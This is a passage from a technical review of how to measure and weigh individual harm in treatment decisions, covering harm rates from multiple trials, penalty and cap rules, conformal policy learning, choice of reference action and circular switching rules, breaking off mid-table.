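The example is therefore at the limit of what is possible, and Mueller and Pearl adjusted the women's figures slightly to get clean results. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023) notes that the bounds give a single figure only in very special cases. Researchers also disagree about whether the 21% should affect the decision to treat. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) shows how a doctor could use the same two kinds of data without calculating a harm rate, by estimating average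 results separately for patients inclined towards each treatment.

### Comparing several trials

Wu and Mao (2025), in *The Promises of Multiple Experiments*, use differences between trials of the same treatment. Let p be the share of people who succeed under a among those who would succeed under a', and let q be the share who succeed under a among those who would fail under a'. In any trial,

μ = pμ' + q(1 − μ')

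Each trial measures μ and μ', which gives one equation in p and q, not enough to determine both. Wu and Mao assume that p and q are the same in every trial and that μ' differs between at least two trials. Those two trials then give two equations with a single solution for p and q.

Suppose 50% of patients in one trial survive without treatment and 60% with it, while in another trial the figures are 80% and 78%. The equations give p = 0.9 and q = 0.3, so the treatment kills a tenth of those who would have survived without it. The harm rate is therefore 5% in the first trial and 8% in the second. From the first trial alone, its harm rate could be anywhere from 0 to 40%. Splitting one large trial in two would not help, because both halves would have the same survival rate without treatment, apart from chance.

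The assumption allows the average effect to vary between trials, but only because the trials contain different proportions of patients who would do well untreated. Wu and Mao warn that it may fail if trials differ in the version of the treatment, how closely patients follow it, the supportive care, or how investigators define the outcome. Unmeasured differences between the patients can also make it fail.

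Such a failure can make a harmless treatment appear harmful. Suppose a treatment never kills anyone. In one trial it raises survival from 50% to 70%, but in another the hospitals give too low a dose and survival stays at 80%. Solving the equations gives p = 0.87, as if the treatment killed 13% of those who would have survived without it. The investigators could not detect the mistake from the two trials alone.

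A third trial makes it possible to test the assumption that p and q are constant. If they are, all the trials must lie on one straight line when μ is plotted against μ', apart from sampling error. A clear departure from the line refutes the assumption. If the trials fit the line, the assumption may still be false, because the test may lack the power to detect a violation. When the outcome has more than two possible values, identifying the joint distribution takes at least as many trials as there are values, and testing the assumption takes at least one more.

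Wu and Mao applied the method to ten trials of chemotherapy after colon cancer surgery, with 9,102 patients in total. They estimated that chemotherapy saves 27.5% of the patients who would otherwise have died within five years (95% confidence interval 6.2% to 48.8%), and that 5.4% of those who would have survived without it die because of it (interval −4.5% to 15.4%). A share can't be negative, so the data are compatible with anything from no such deaths to 15.4%. The results of the ten trials were consistent with a straight line (p-value 0.325).

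For recurrence of the cancer within three years, the trial results also fitted a line, but the intervals for the harm rate were above zero in all ten. If p and q are constant, chemotherapy led to a recurrence in some patients who would not otherwise have had one, so assuming monotonicity for that outcome would probably be wrong.

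## How can harm be weighed against average gain?

A doctor who has estimated a harm rate still has to decide how much average gain would justify it. She can subtract a penalty for harm from the average effect, or she can set a limit on harm and look for the best average result within that limit. Li, Wu and Shi chose a penalty designed for a series of decisions, but it is easier to follow for a single choice between a and a'.

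### Subtracting a penalty

Li and colleagues replace the outcome of action a with a penalised outcome,

R(a) = Y(a) − β · HR(x; a, a')

where β is a positive number that the decision-maker chooses. The reference action a' carries no penalty, because its harm rate against itself is zero. Action a therefore has the higher expected score in state x when

Δ(x) > β · HR(x; a, a')

In their example with four patients, surgery beats medication by 0.25 on average in the second state but leaves half the patients worse off. The doctor should therefore switch to medication once β exceeds 0.5.

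If she penalises the harm value instead, she chooses a when Δ(x) > β · HQ(x; a, a'). Since the average effect equals the benefit value minus the harm value, this condition is the same as

benefit value > (1 + β) · harm value

A doctor with a β of 1 wants the expected gains to be more than twice the expected losses. With a β of zero, she picks the action with the better average.

The two versions of β have different units. In the harm-value version, β is a pure number that sets how much more heavily a year lost counts than a year gained. In the harm-rate version, β is an amount of outcome, such as three years of life, subtracted for each person whom a leaves worse off. If β is three years, a patient who loses one hour counts as a loss of three years and one hour. Someone who switches from measuring survival in years to months must multiply the harm-rate β by twelve but can leave the harm-value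 β unchanged.

Suppose D follows a normal distribution with Δ = 1 year and s = 2 years. The harm rate is 0.31 and the harm value is 0.40 years. The doctor rejects a once β exceeds about 3.2 years in the harm-rate version, or about 2.5 in the harm-value version.

The choice between the versions can matter more than the size of β. These are the three distributions from earlier that share an average effect of 1.1 and a spread of 6.3, with the value of β at which a doctor would stop choosing *a*.

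| Distribution of D | Limit for β, harm rate | Limit for β, harm value |
|---|---|---|
| 90% lose 1, 10% gain 20 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Normal | 2.6 | 0.5 |
| 90% gain 3.2, 10% lose 17.8 | 11 | 0.6 |

A doctor who subtracts two years of gain for each person harmed would reject the first action and accept the last, while a doctor who gives the harm value a weight of β = 1 would do the opposite.

### Causing a death and failing to prevent one

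When outcomes are successes and failures, the harm rate equals the harm value, and the two versions of the penalty coincide. Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, arrive at the same rule from medical ethics. The principle "do no harm" suggests that killing a patient who would have lived is worse than failing to save one who would have died. They therefore give a weight u_g to each patient whom a treatment saves and a weight u_l to each patient whom it kills. Ignoring the cost of the treatment, a doctor should use it when

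u_g · benefit rate ≥ u_l · harm rate

The benefit rate is Δ + HR, so this becomes

Δ ≥ (u_l/u_g − 1) · HR

β is the fraction in brackets minus one. A doctor who thinks that killing a patient is twice as bad as failing to save one has a β of 1. If she thought that failing to save a patient was worse than killing one, β would be negative, and she might accept a treatment that kills more people than it saves.

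She cannot get the same result by scoring only what actually happens, even if she scores a death after treatment as worse than a death without it. Under such a scheme, the scores for survival and death after treatment differ by a fixed amount. For a patient who would have died without treatment, this amount is the difference between saving the patient and treating them in vain, which has to be u_g. For a patient who would have lived without treatment, the same amount is the difference between treating the patient harmlessly and killing them, which has to be u_l. The scheme therefore works only if the two weights are equal, so anyone who thinks that unobservable outcomes should not affect a choice must reject unequal weights of this kind.

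### Harm aversion and risk aversion

Disliking harm is different from disliking risk, although Li and colleagues describe β as a risk-aversion factor. Richens and colleagues, who penalise the harm value with a weight they call "harm aversion", illustrate the difference with an investor, Alice. She has invested $80 and expects a normally distributed return with a mean and standard deviation of $100 each. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any factor up to 20, make a trade that is certain to add $10 to her return, or cancel the investment and give her back $80.

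An assistant that maximises the average return multiplies Alice's investment by 20, so if she would have lost $100, she loses $2,000. The usual remedy in portfolio theory is to subtract a multiple of the variance from the average. An assistant that does this never makes the clever trade, however large the multiple, even though the trade would leave Alice $10 better off whatever the market did. The trade doesn't change the variance of her return, so any multiple large enough to make the trade score higher than a bigger investment also makes cancelling score higher than both.

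An assistant that penalises the harm value compares each option with leaving the investment alone, so the trade has a harm value of zero. With these numbers, the assistant multiplies the investment by 20 if β is below about 12, and makes the trade if β is higher. It never cancels, because cancelling lowers the average return and harms Alice whenever the market does well.

### An early test on drug doses

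Richens and colleagues also tested harm-averse choice on doses of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They used a model fitted to data from several randomised trials to predict how much each daily dose reduces the severity of a patient's symptoms. The reference action was a dose of zero.

The dose with the largest average effect was 19.3 mg a day. With a β of 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. A dose that gave up 0.2% of the maximum average effect halved the harm value, and one that gave up 2% cut it by 90%. One would expect roughly this pattern wherever the average effect rises to a smooth peak. The curve is almost flat there, so a slightly lower dose reduces the average effect very little, while harm may still be rising steeply with the dose.

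Richens and colleagues defend a β of 100, which sounds extreme, on the grounds that medicine demands a high ratio of benefit to harm. At that β, the rule still ranked 17.3 mg above no drug, so the harm value at that dose in this model must have been at most a hundredth of the average effect.

The harm in this test was calculated from a model, not observed. Like the regression model discussed earlier, this model keeps each patient's random terms the same whatever the treatment. The 90% reduction therefore applies to the model and might be different in real patients.

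Richens and colleagues then changed the model so that untreated patients' symptoms varied widely and higher doses reduced the variation. Penalising variance now led to a dose with a smaller average effect and a larger harm value than the dose that worked best on average. In the original model, it had led to lower, less harmful doses.

### Setting a limit on harm

Some people find it easier to name an acceptable harm rate than to choose β. They can look for the policy (a rule for choosing an action in each state) that has the best average outcome while keeping the harm rate below a cap. Suppose two groups of equal size could receive action a. In group 1, it adds one year on average and harms 10% of members. In group 2, it adds two years on average and harms 30%.

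| Who receives a | Average gain in the population | Harm rate in the population |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Group 1 | 0.5 years | 5% |
| Group 2 | 1 year | 15% |
| Both groups | 1.5 years | 20% |

A doctor who uses a penalty with a β of eight years gives a to group 1 only, because the average gain of 1 year exceeds the penalty of 0.8 in group 1, but the gain of 2 years does not exceed the penalty of 2.4 in group 2. The same policy is best for a doctor with a 5% cap on harm. In general, a policy that is optimal for some β has the best average outcome among all policies that do no more harm than it does. If another policy did no more harm and had a better average outcome, its penalised average would also be higher, and the first policy would not have been optimal for that β.

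The reverse can fail. With a cap of 15%, the best policy in the table gives a to group 2 only, but no β leads to that policy. The penalty rule gives a to both groups when β is below 6.7 years, to group 1 only when β is between 6.7 and 10 years, and to nobody when β is above 10 years. Group 1 always comes first because it offers more average gain for each person harmed.

Allowing the doctor to randomise closes the gap. She can give a to everyone in group 1 and to two thirds of group 2, chosen at random. This harms exactly 15% of the population and adds about 1.17 years on average, which is better than giving a to group 2 alone. This policy is also optimal when β is 6.7 years, the value at which a and a' score equally well in group 2. That β is the rate at which loosening the cap raises the average gain, so allowing one more person in a hundred to be worse off would add 0.067 years to the average.

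The doctor doesn't need to randomise if the population contains many small groups with different ratios of gain to harm. She can work down the list from the best ratio and stop when she reaches the cap. *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* studies changes from a policy already in use, with a cap on either the probability of harm or its expected size in the worst case. It gives conditions under which the best change has a similar form, with groups ranked by a priority score.

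A cap on harm across the whole population may allow more harm in one group than in another. In the randomised policy above, action a harms 10% of group 1 and 20% of group 2. A doctor who objects to this could set a separate cap for each group, though this would lower the average gain somewhat.

Ben-Michael and colleagues describe a related problem in which the doctor tries to minimise the share of patients who miss a useful treatment, while capping the share who receive a harmful treatment and the share who receive any treatment. They note that these caps correspond to particular values of the weights and the treatment's cost.

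### Choosing when the harm rate is only a range

Both approaches need a figure for harm, and the data usually provide only a range. A cautious doctor can use the ceiling. For successes and failures, she then chooses a when

Δ ≥ β · min(μ', 1 − μ)

where μ and μ' are again the success rates under a and a' in that state. The rule has a simple reading. If the two success rates add up to less than 1, a must multiply the success rate by at least 1 + β. If they add up to more than 1, a must divide the failure rate by at least 1 + β. With a β of 1, a doctor would want a treatment to double a low success rate or halve a low failure rate.

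The sepsis drug Xigris reduced deaths in its trial from 31% to 25%, a factor of 1.24. A cautious doctor would therefore reject it if β were above 0.24, meaning that she counted a patient killed as more than 1.24 times as important as a patient saved. If she assumed that a patient's outcomes with and without the drug were independent, the harm rate would be 17% and she would accept the drug up to a β of 0.35. If the harm rate were at its minimum of zero, meaning that the drug killed nobody who would have lived without it, she would accept it at any β.

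Caution can lead a doctor to withhold a drug that would save lives, because the highest possible harm rate is often far above any believable one. Suppose a drug raises survival from 50% to 70%, so that its harm rate lies between 0 and 30%, and that β is 1. The cautious doctor withholds the drug because the average gain, 0.2, is less than the highest possible harm rate, 0.3. If the drug harms nobody, a fifth of her patients die when it would have saved them.

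Ben-Michael and colleagues show that such a rule can withhold treatment even when a doctor who knew the true harm rate, and gave it the same weight, would treat. They attribute the excess caution to the rule being designed to avoid doing worse than treating nobody, which leaves out the benefit that treatment might have brought.

Their alternative, minimax regret, minimises the doctor's largest possible shortfall compared with someone who knows the true harm rate. If she gives the drug and the harm rate is 30%, the penalised result is 0.1 worse than if she had withheld it. If she withholds the drug and it would have harmed nobody, she forgoes 0.2. The second loss is larger, so she should give the drug. When a is better on average, β is positive and treatment has no cost of its own, their formula amounts to using half the ceiling instead of the full ceiling. The sepsis drug would then be acceptable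 up to a β of 0.48.

They applied both rules to the intensive-care patients in the heart catheter study described earlier. They estimated that the procedure raises mortality at 30 days by 4.5 percentage points on average (standard error 1.2), although it may lead to life-saving treatment for some patients. They held u_g at 1 and varied u_l from 0.5 to 2. As u_l rose above 1, both rules assigned the catheter to fewer patients, but the regret rule's assignments changed less.

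With equal weights, a decision tree based on clinical variables selected which patients got the catheter. Under this policy, the catheter could harm at most about 6% of all patients, but over 18% might miss a catheter that would have saved them. A policy that used the catheter on almost nobody brought the possible harm close to zero, but raised the share who might miss a useful catheter to as much as 25%. Expected mortality also rose, as it must when the estimates are accurate, because equal weights minimise deaths.

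Another way to lose less average gain to caution is to make an assumption that lowers the upper bound on the harm rate. *Trustworthy Policy Learning under the Counterfactual No-Harm Criterion* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) brought individual harm into research on learning policies from data. Earlier methods aimed at the well-being of subgroups and rarely considered whether a policy left individuals worse off. According to *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026), this 2023 method assumes that a person's two outcomes are not negatively correlated. If that assumption is false, the policy may do more harm than its cap allows.

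### A guarantee for the next patient

Jin and Egami propose a method that needs no such assumption. It is for binary outcomes, with no treatment as the reference action, and its target is

Pr(the next person does worse under the policy than with no treatment) ≤ α

where α is the cap. Among 1,000 new patients and with an α of 0.1, the policy should harm no more than 100 on average.

A doctor can easily meet this target by ignoring everything she knows about her patients and treating each of them with probability α. Treatment can harm only people who receive it, so the probability of harm cannot exceed α. But with an α of 0.1, nine patients in ten would go untreated, including most of those whom the treatment would help. It is harder to keep the probability of harm at or below α while treating as many as possible of the patients it would help.

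Their method adapts conformal prediction, a family of techniques that turns any predictive model into one with a guaranteed error rate by checking it against data that the model has not seen. For a randomised trial in which a coin decides who is treated, it has these steps:

1. Split the trial's participants into two sets. Use the first to estimate success rates with and without treatment for each state, and from these the average effect and the ceiling on the harm rate.
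2. Rank people by the estimated average effect divided by the estimated ceiling, so that those with the most gain for each unit of possible harm come first.
3. In the second set, mark everyone whom treatment might harm. These are the treated people who failed and the untreated people who succeeded.
4. For a new patient, count the marked people who rank at least as high as the patient does. Add one, and divide by the size of the second set plus one. The result is the patient's p-value.
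5. Treat the patient if the p-value is at most α and the estimated average effect is positive.

If the second set contains 199 people and 15 marked people rank at least as high as the new patient, the p-value is 16/200, or 8%. This is below an α of 0.1, so the doctor treats the patient.

The guarantee follows from a counting argument. Anyone whom treatment would harm fails if treated and succeeds if not, so step 3 marks every such person, along with many others. When all 200 people, including the new patient, are ranked, the new patient can be someone whom treatment would harm and still have a p-value of at most 10% only if he or she is among the first 20 such people. The new patient comes from the same population as the others, so the chance of being one of those 20 is at most 20 in 200.

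The cap holds even if the estimates from step 1 are inaccurate. However, poor estimates give a poor ranking, and the policy then treats the wrong people or too few of them.

Marking too many people would make the method needlessly strict, so Jin and Egami do not use everyone in the second set. In states where failure under treatment is rarer than success without it, they use only treated people. In other states, they use only untreated people. The marked share in each state then matches the ceiling on the harm rate. They prove that, as the sample grows, the average outcome approaches the best that any policy could achieve while keeping harm below α for every pairing of outcomes consistent with the data. The proof assumes that the estimated success rates approach the true ones and that no sizeable group shares a single value of the ratio used for ranking. The second assumption removes the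 need to randomise.

The guarantee requires new patients to come from the same population as the trial. It also requires each patient's chance of treatment to be known, which it isn't in an observational study. In that case the cap holds only approximately, in large samples, and only if the investigators correctly model either who receives treatment or their outcomes. In simulations where both models were wrong, harm could exceed the cap by a moderate amount.

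The cap also limits harm as a share of all patients, including those who go untreated. If a policy treats only a fifth of patients, an α of 0.1 would allow it to harm up to half of the people it treats.

Jin and Egami compared their conformal method with three others in artificial trials of 500 to 2,000 people, with a cap of 10%. One maximised the average outcome, one trusted the estimated ceilings without checking them, and the third was the method of Li, Zheng and colleagues. All three went far over the cap, while the conformal method stayed close to it. The trials put the method of Li, Zheng and colleagues at a disadvantage, because Jin and Egami paired the outcomes to produce as much harm as possible, which violates its assumption of no negative correlation.

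Jin and Egami also applied the method to an experiment by Costello and colleagues, which tested whether a persuasive conversation with ChatGPT could talk people out of a conspiracy theory they believed. The control group had a neutral conversation instead. Success meant a belief rating below 50 afterwards, so the treatment harmed anyone whose rating would have been below 50 after the neutral conversation but not after the persuasive one. Jin and Egami set the cap at 2.5% and tested the policies on 667 participants.

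| Policy | People treated | Estimated ceiling on harm | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everybody | 667 | 3.9% | 27.4% |
| Conformal, for the best average | 605 | 2.5% | 25.4% |
| Conformal, for the most people treated | 615 | 2.1% | 25.0% |
| Treat 2.5% at random | 16 | 0.1% | 10.4% |
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 10.0% |

Jin and Egami conclude that treating everybody exceeds the cap. The evidence is weak, because the 3.9% is an estimate of the highest possible harm rate and has a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, so the true harm rate could easily be below 2.5%.

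The table also gives a rough idea of how much the cap reduces average success. Compared with treating everybody, the conformal policy with the best average has a success rate 2 percentage points lower and a ceiling on harm about 1.4 points lower. Even if harm were at its ceiling under both policies, this trade would be worthwhile only for someone with a β of at least 1.4, who counts one person harmed as heavily as at least 2.4 people helped.

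## Harm compared with what, and what if there are more than two actions?

A doctor can't calculate the harm rate of surgery until she has decided what to compare it with. Even with only two treatments, she has to decide which is the reference. Li and colleagues describe two ways to do this, which can lead to opposite choices.

### Two ways to order the actions

In Li and colleagues' formal definition, a is the action that does better on average and a' is the other one. Elsewhere in the same paper, they order the actions beforehand by severity or cost. For cancer, surgery would then rank above chemotherapy, and chemotherapy above medication. The two orders agree whenever the more severe treatment works better, but it doesn't always. Li and colleagues cite Wilt and colleagues, who found that surgery did not improve survival and lowered many patients' quality of life.

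Suppose each of four patients would live five years on medication. With surgery, one would live ten years and the others two years each, so medication is better by one year on average.

| Order | a | a' | Average effect | Harm rate | Harm value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By severity | Surgery | Medication | −1 | 3/4 | 2.25 |
| By average result | Medication | Surgery | 1 | 1/4 | 1.25 |

The formulas work in both rows, but the order of the treatments matters once the doctor subtracts a penalty for harm. If she orders them by severity, the penalty applies to surgery, which was already worse on average, so she chooses medication whatever the value of β. If she orders them by average result, the penalty applies to medication. With β = 1 on the harm value, she rejects medication because its average gain of 1 is less than the penalty of 1.25. She then operates on all four patients, which saves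 one of them from losing five years, but the other three each lose three years.

This happens because a penalty can only push the doctor towards the reference action. If the reference is always the treatment with the worse average, the penalty can only move her towards that treatment. Using the milder treatment as the reference means the penalty can only make her more reluctant to use the severe one, which is much closer to what people mean by "do no harm". Ordering by average result is also unstable when two treatments are almost equally good, because a small change in the estimates can swap their roles. The doctor then has to switch to whichever treatment now has the slightly worse estimated average.

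In their experiments, Li and colleagues always measure harm against action 0. They do this even in a simulation where the average effect of action 1 compared with action 0 is −0.6x, which makes action 1 worse on average in every state where x is positive. In their HIV data, the four actions combine two groups of base drugs with two groups of complementary drugs, so action 0 is itself a combination of drugs. The harm rate of 26.8% for the policy that ignores harm is therefore an estimate of how many patients would do better on that combination, not how many would do better on no drugs.

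The reference action can also vary from patient to patient. Li and colleagues define a version of the harm rate that compares a new policy with an old one, where the reference is the action the old policy would have taken in the same state. This harm rate is zero wherever the two policies choose the same action.

### No treatment, standard care or a default outcome

The counterfactual comparative account compares performing an action with not performing it, which suggests that the reference should always be inaction. Richens and colleagues prefer a default action that depends on the question. To measure harm, they would compare a medicine with a placebo, and a negligent medical decision with standard clinical policy.

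Their two imaginary treatments show how much depends on the default. Both raise survival from 50% to 80%, but treatment 1 never kills anyone and treatment 2 kills 20% of patients. If the effects of treatment 1, treatment 2 and no treatment are independent of one another, these are the harm rates for every choice of reference:

| Action | Compared with no treatment | Compared with treatment 1 | Compared with treatment 2 |
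|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 30% | 40% |
| Treatment 1 | 0 | 0 | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 10% | 16% | 0 |

The two treatments are equally good on average, so a doctor who penalises harm relative to no treatment will prefer treatment 1 at any positive β. If treatment 2 is standard care at her hospital and she uses that as her reference, she will prefer treatment 2. Switching to treatment 1 would leave 16% of patients worse off and another 16% better off, but the penalty gives extra weight only to the losses.

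In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) object to using no treatment as the default, because a doctor who treated nobody would then harm nobody. They say she would have to prefer no treatment to treatment 2, which is true if she only minimises harm. If she instead subtracts β times the harm from the benefit, she would prefer no treatment only if β were above 3, because treatment 2 raises survival by 30 percentage points and harms 10% of patients. The objection does apply at the β of 100 that Richens and colleagues used for drug doses.

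Beckers and colleagues replace the default action with a default utility, d, which is the level of well-being below which an outcome can count as harmful. They compare the action taken with every alternative, not just one. If the action caused an outcome with utility u, and an alternative would have led to utility u', the harm relative to that alternative is

max(0, min(d, u') − u)

The harm from the action is the largest of these figures. For the two treatments, they set d at the utility of being cured. Treatment 1 then harms the patients who die after receiving it and whom treatment 2 would have cured, which is 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%, of all patients. Treatment 2 harms 20%. By the same calculation, no treatment harms 46%, so a doctor can no longer avoid harm by refusing to treat anyone.

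The choice of d can determine which treatment is less harmful. In another of their examples, medication keeps a patient stable, with utility 0.5. Surgery cures the patient, with utility 1, but has a small probability p of death, with utility 0. If d is 1, the expected harm is 0.5 for medication and p for surgery, so surgery is less harmful. If the patient has got used to life on medication and d is 0.5, the expected harm is 0 for medication and 0.5p for surgery, so medication is less harmful.

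People may disagree about the default, and Beckers and colleagues regard this as an advantage of their definition because it shows what a dispute is about. Their earlier paper, *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), describes an imaginary hospital that looks for brain tumours with a program that is more accurate overall than human doctors. The program misses one patient's operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares the death with what would probably have happened if a human had read the scan. The hospital replies that using the program is the best policy, and that the only fair comparison is with other outcomes possible under that policy.

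A default utility has its own drawback, because it ignores losses above the default. Suppose Alice has $30 in cash after a restaurant meal, and the customary tip is $20. If she leaves $20, Beckers and colleagues count no harm to the waiter, although he is $10 worse off than if she had left all $30. The harm value would include that $10. Ignoring the loss is reasonable for a tip, but with a drug, the same method would ignore a patient's loss of five years of life if the patient still lived past the default age.

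### When something else would have caused the same loss

The best-known difficulty for the counterfactual comparative account is pre-emption, in which one cause brings about a result before another can. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a military drone has to choose whether to bomb one of two neighbouring camps. One holds refugees, and the other holds rebels who are about to kill all the refugees. The drone bombs the refugee camp by mistake. The refugees would have died anyway, so the bombing did not leave them worse off, but most people would say it harmed them.

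Cases like this led the philosopher Ben Bradley to call harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and to propose replacing it with notions that don't have such difficulties. Beckers and colleagues think a better definition of causation solves the problem. To test whether the bombing caused the deaths, they imagine that it did not happen but keep some other facts as they actually were, including the fact that the rebels did not kill the refugees. The refugees would then have lived without the bombing, so by this test the bombing caused their deaths.

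Compared with no treatment, treatment 2 has a harm rate of 10%, while Beckers and colleagues count all 20% of patients whom it kills. Their figure is more useful for deciding whether a treatment caused a death, but the harm rate is more useful to a doctor choosing between treatment 2 and no treatment, because half of the patients whom treatment 2 kills would also die without it.

Another puzzle concerns how to rank several harms. The philosopher Alastair Norcross compared one premature death, five million moderate headaches, and five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of death. He claimed that most people find the death worse than the headaches, and the headaches worse than the risk, since people will risk a crash to drive to a pharmacy for painkillers. Yet if the risk comes from a poisonous gas, they find it worse than one death, so the ranking is circular. Beckers and colleagues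 reply that people treat the familiar risk of driving as almost zero and exaggerate the unfamiliar risk of gas, so the two risks should be counted separately and the example involves four harms rather than three.

This explanation relies on people misjudging small probabilities. Harm rates can also go round in a circle when everyone knows the probabilities exactly.

### Three treatments for tuberculosis

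Sawant and Stensrud add a second trial to the hypothetical tuberculosis example described earlier, which compared strong antibiotics with no treatment. The second trial compares the strong antibiotics with weaker ones that have no side effects. The weak antibiotics cure one sixth of patients, and the remaining patients develop a form of tuberculosis that resists weak antibiotics but not strong ones.

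| Outcome, from worst to best | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Death within a year | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3. Multiple drug-resistant tuberculosis | 0 | 0 | 5/6 |
| 4. Latent tuberculosis | 5/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Cure with some side effects | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 6. Cure without side effects | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |

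Sawant and Stensrud consider a doctor who switches to a new treatment if at least as many patients gain from it as lose. The two trials allow these ranges:

| Switch | Share who gain | Share who lose |
|---|---|---|
| From no treatment to strong antibiotics | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| From strong to weak antibiotics | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| From no treatment to weak antibiotics | 1/6 to 1/3 | 2/3 to 5/6 |

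Switching from strong to weak antibiotics benefits the half of patients who would develop the extensively resistant form on the strong drugs, because both possible outcomes of the weak drugs are better. The other half would be cured with side effects on the strong drugs, so they gain only if the weak drugs also cure them, and the weak drugs cure at most one sixth.

The doctor therefore switches from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then from strong to weak. Yet at least two thirds of her patients are now worse off than they would be with no treatment. By her rule, she should stop treating them and then start again with strong antibiotics.

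This result does not depend on a strange pairing of outcomes. Sawant and Stensrud give a population in which the healthier patients tend to do better under every treatment. For every six patients, their outcomes, numbered as above, are:

| Patients | No treatment | Strong | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

(The paper prints 6 for the weak antibiotics in the third row, but only 3 fits the stated cure rate.) Four of the six patients gain from switching from no treatment to strong antibiotics, four from switching from strong to weak, and four from switching from weak back to no treatment. The example satisfies rank preservation, because no patient does better than another under one treatment and worse than that same patient under a different one. So rank preservation does not rule out such a circle, and neither would knowing both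 potential outcomes of every patient.

The circle arises because the rule ignores the size of gains and losses. A patient who escapes death and a patient who escapes side effects each count as one gain. All three treatments average 3.5 on the scale from 1 to 6, so the gains and losses cancel exactly.

Other scales rank the treatments, but the ranking depends on the scale. Sawant and Stensrud first give the six outcomes the values 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10. Strong antibiotics then have the best average, at 6, followed by weak antibiotics at 5 and no treatment at 4.2. They then use the values 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, which rank the outcomes the same way but reverse the order of the treatments, with averages of 6.7 for no treatment, 5.8 for weak antibiotics and 5 for strong ones.

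### Which rules can go round in circles?

If outcomes are either success or failure, the rule in the tuberculosis example can't rank actions in a circle. The share of people who gain minus the share who lose is then the average effect, which is the difference between the two actions' success rates. So if strong antibiotics are better than nothing on average and weak ones are better than strong, weak ones must be better than nothing.

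Giving losses more weight does not necessarily remove the circle when there are more outcomes. Suppose the doctor switches only if the share who gain is at least w times the share who lose. In the population of six, she accepts all three switches if w is at most 2. If w is above 2, she accepts none and stays with the treatment she started with.

With more treatments, the doctor can go in circles at higher weights. Suppose there are ten treatments and ten patients with ten different outcomes, from 1 to 10. Each switch from one treatment to the next raises every patient's outcome by one, except for the patient at 10, who falls to 1. Nine patients gain and one loses, so the doctor accepts every switch even if w is 9. After ten switches, she is back at the first treatment and everyone has the outcome they started with.

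The penalty rules from the previous section behave differently. Neither Sawant and Stensrud nor Li and colleagues prove the following result, but the derivation is short. Suppose there is one joint distribution of outcomes under all the treatments, and the doctor switches from a' to a only if Δ > β · HR, where β is not negative. For a single patient, give the switch the score

g(D) = D − β · 1{D < 0}

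The mean of g(D) is Δ − β · HR, so the doctor accepts a switch exactly when its mean score is positive. Now let D₁ be a patient's change in outcome from one switch and D₂ the change from the next. Switching directly from the first treatment to the last changes the outcome by D₁ + D₂. If this sum is negative, at least one of the two changes must be negative too, so the direct switch never incurs more penalties than the two steps together. Therefore

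g(D₁ + D₂) ≥ g(D₁) + g(D₂)

A function with this property is superadditive. Taking means shows that if the doctor accepts both steps, she also accepts the direct switch, so the rule is transitive. Superadditivity also rules out cycles of accepted switches. A series of switches that ends where it began leaves every patient with a total change of zero, and g(0) is 0, so the mean scores of the steps can't all be positive.

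The same proof works for the harm value, with g(D) = D − β · max(0, −D), because a patient's loss from the direct switch is never more than the sum of the losses from the two steps. The proof fails for the rule in the tuberculosis example, which scores each gain as 1 and each loss as −1, because two small gains score 2 in total but the larger gain they add up to scores only 1.

The doctor must use the same joint distribution throughout. If she assumes that patients keep their rank between no treatment and strong antibiotics, and between strong and weak antibiotics, she can't also assume that outcomes with weak antibiotics and with no treatment are independent. If her assumptions are inconsistent, she might accept both steps but reject the direct switch. But she can safely use the ceiling on harm for every switch. She can extend any pairing of outcomes under the first and last treatments to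 include the treatment in between, so the ceiling for the direct switch is at most the sum of the ceilings for the two steps.

Even when the rules are transitive, they can favor the current treatment. In the tuberculosis example, every switch has an average effect of zero on the scale from 1 to 6 and leaves some patients worse off, so a doctor with any positive β rejects every switch. She will continue her current practice, whether that is no treatment or weak antibiotics.

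This attachment to the reference can also stop her from reaching a treatment that she would accept. Suppose two patients would each live five years on drug A. Drug B would give them eight and four years, and drug C would give them seven years each. With a β of four years on the harm rate:

| Switch | Average gain | Harm rate | Penalty | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From A to B | 1 | 1/2 | 2 | Reject |
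| From B to C | 1 | 1/2 | 2 | Reject |
| From A to C | 2 | 0 | 0 | Accept |

A doctor who uses drug A should compare it with every alternative, because drug C is better for both patients. If she considered only drug B and rejected it, she would not learn this. A doctor who already uses drug B will keep it, even though drug C is better by a year on average.

### Changing a policy already in use

In practice, patients are often already on different treatments. *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* takes each person's current treatment as the reference and studies whom to switch, and to which treatment, under its cap on worst-case harm. Anyone who stays on their current treatment counts as unharmed, however bad that treatment is.

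The paper proves that, under certain conditions, an optimal plan has two features, "leapfrogging" and "lexical ordering". Leapfrogging means that anyone who changes treatment moves straight to the one that is best on average in their state. Lexical ordering means that each group of people in the same state and on the same current treatment gets a priority score, and the policymaker moves groups in order from the highest score, so if one group stays where it is, every group with a lower score does too.

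When the outcomes are success and failure, both features hold without any assumption about how people's potential outcomes are related. If μ is a group's success rate on its current treatment and μ* is its success rate on the best one, the priority score is

(μ* − μ) / min(μ, 1 − μ*)

This is the average gain divided by the ceiling on the harm rate. The paper illustrates it with two types of people and three treatments. The best treatment is different for each type, and the table shows the people who are not yet receiving it:

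| Group | Success rate now | Best success rate | Average gain | Ceiling on harm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
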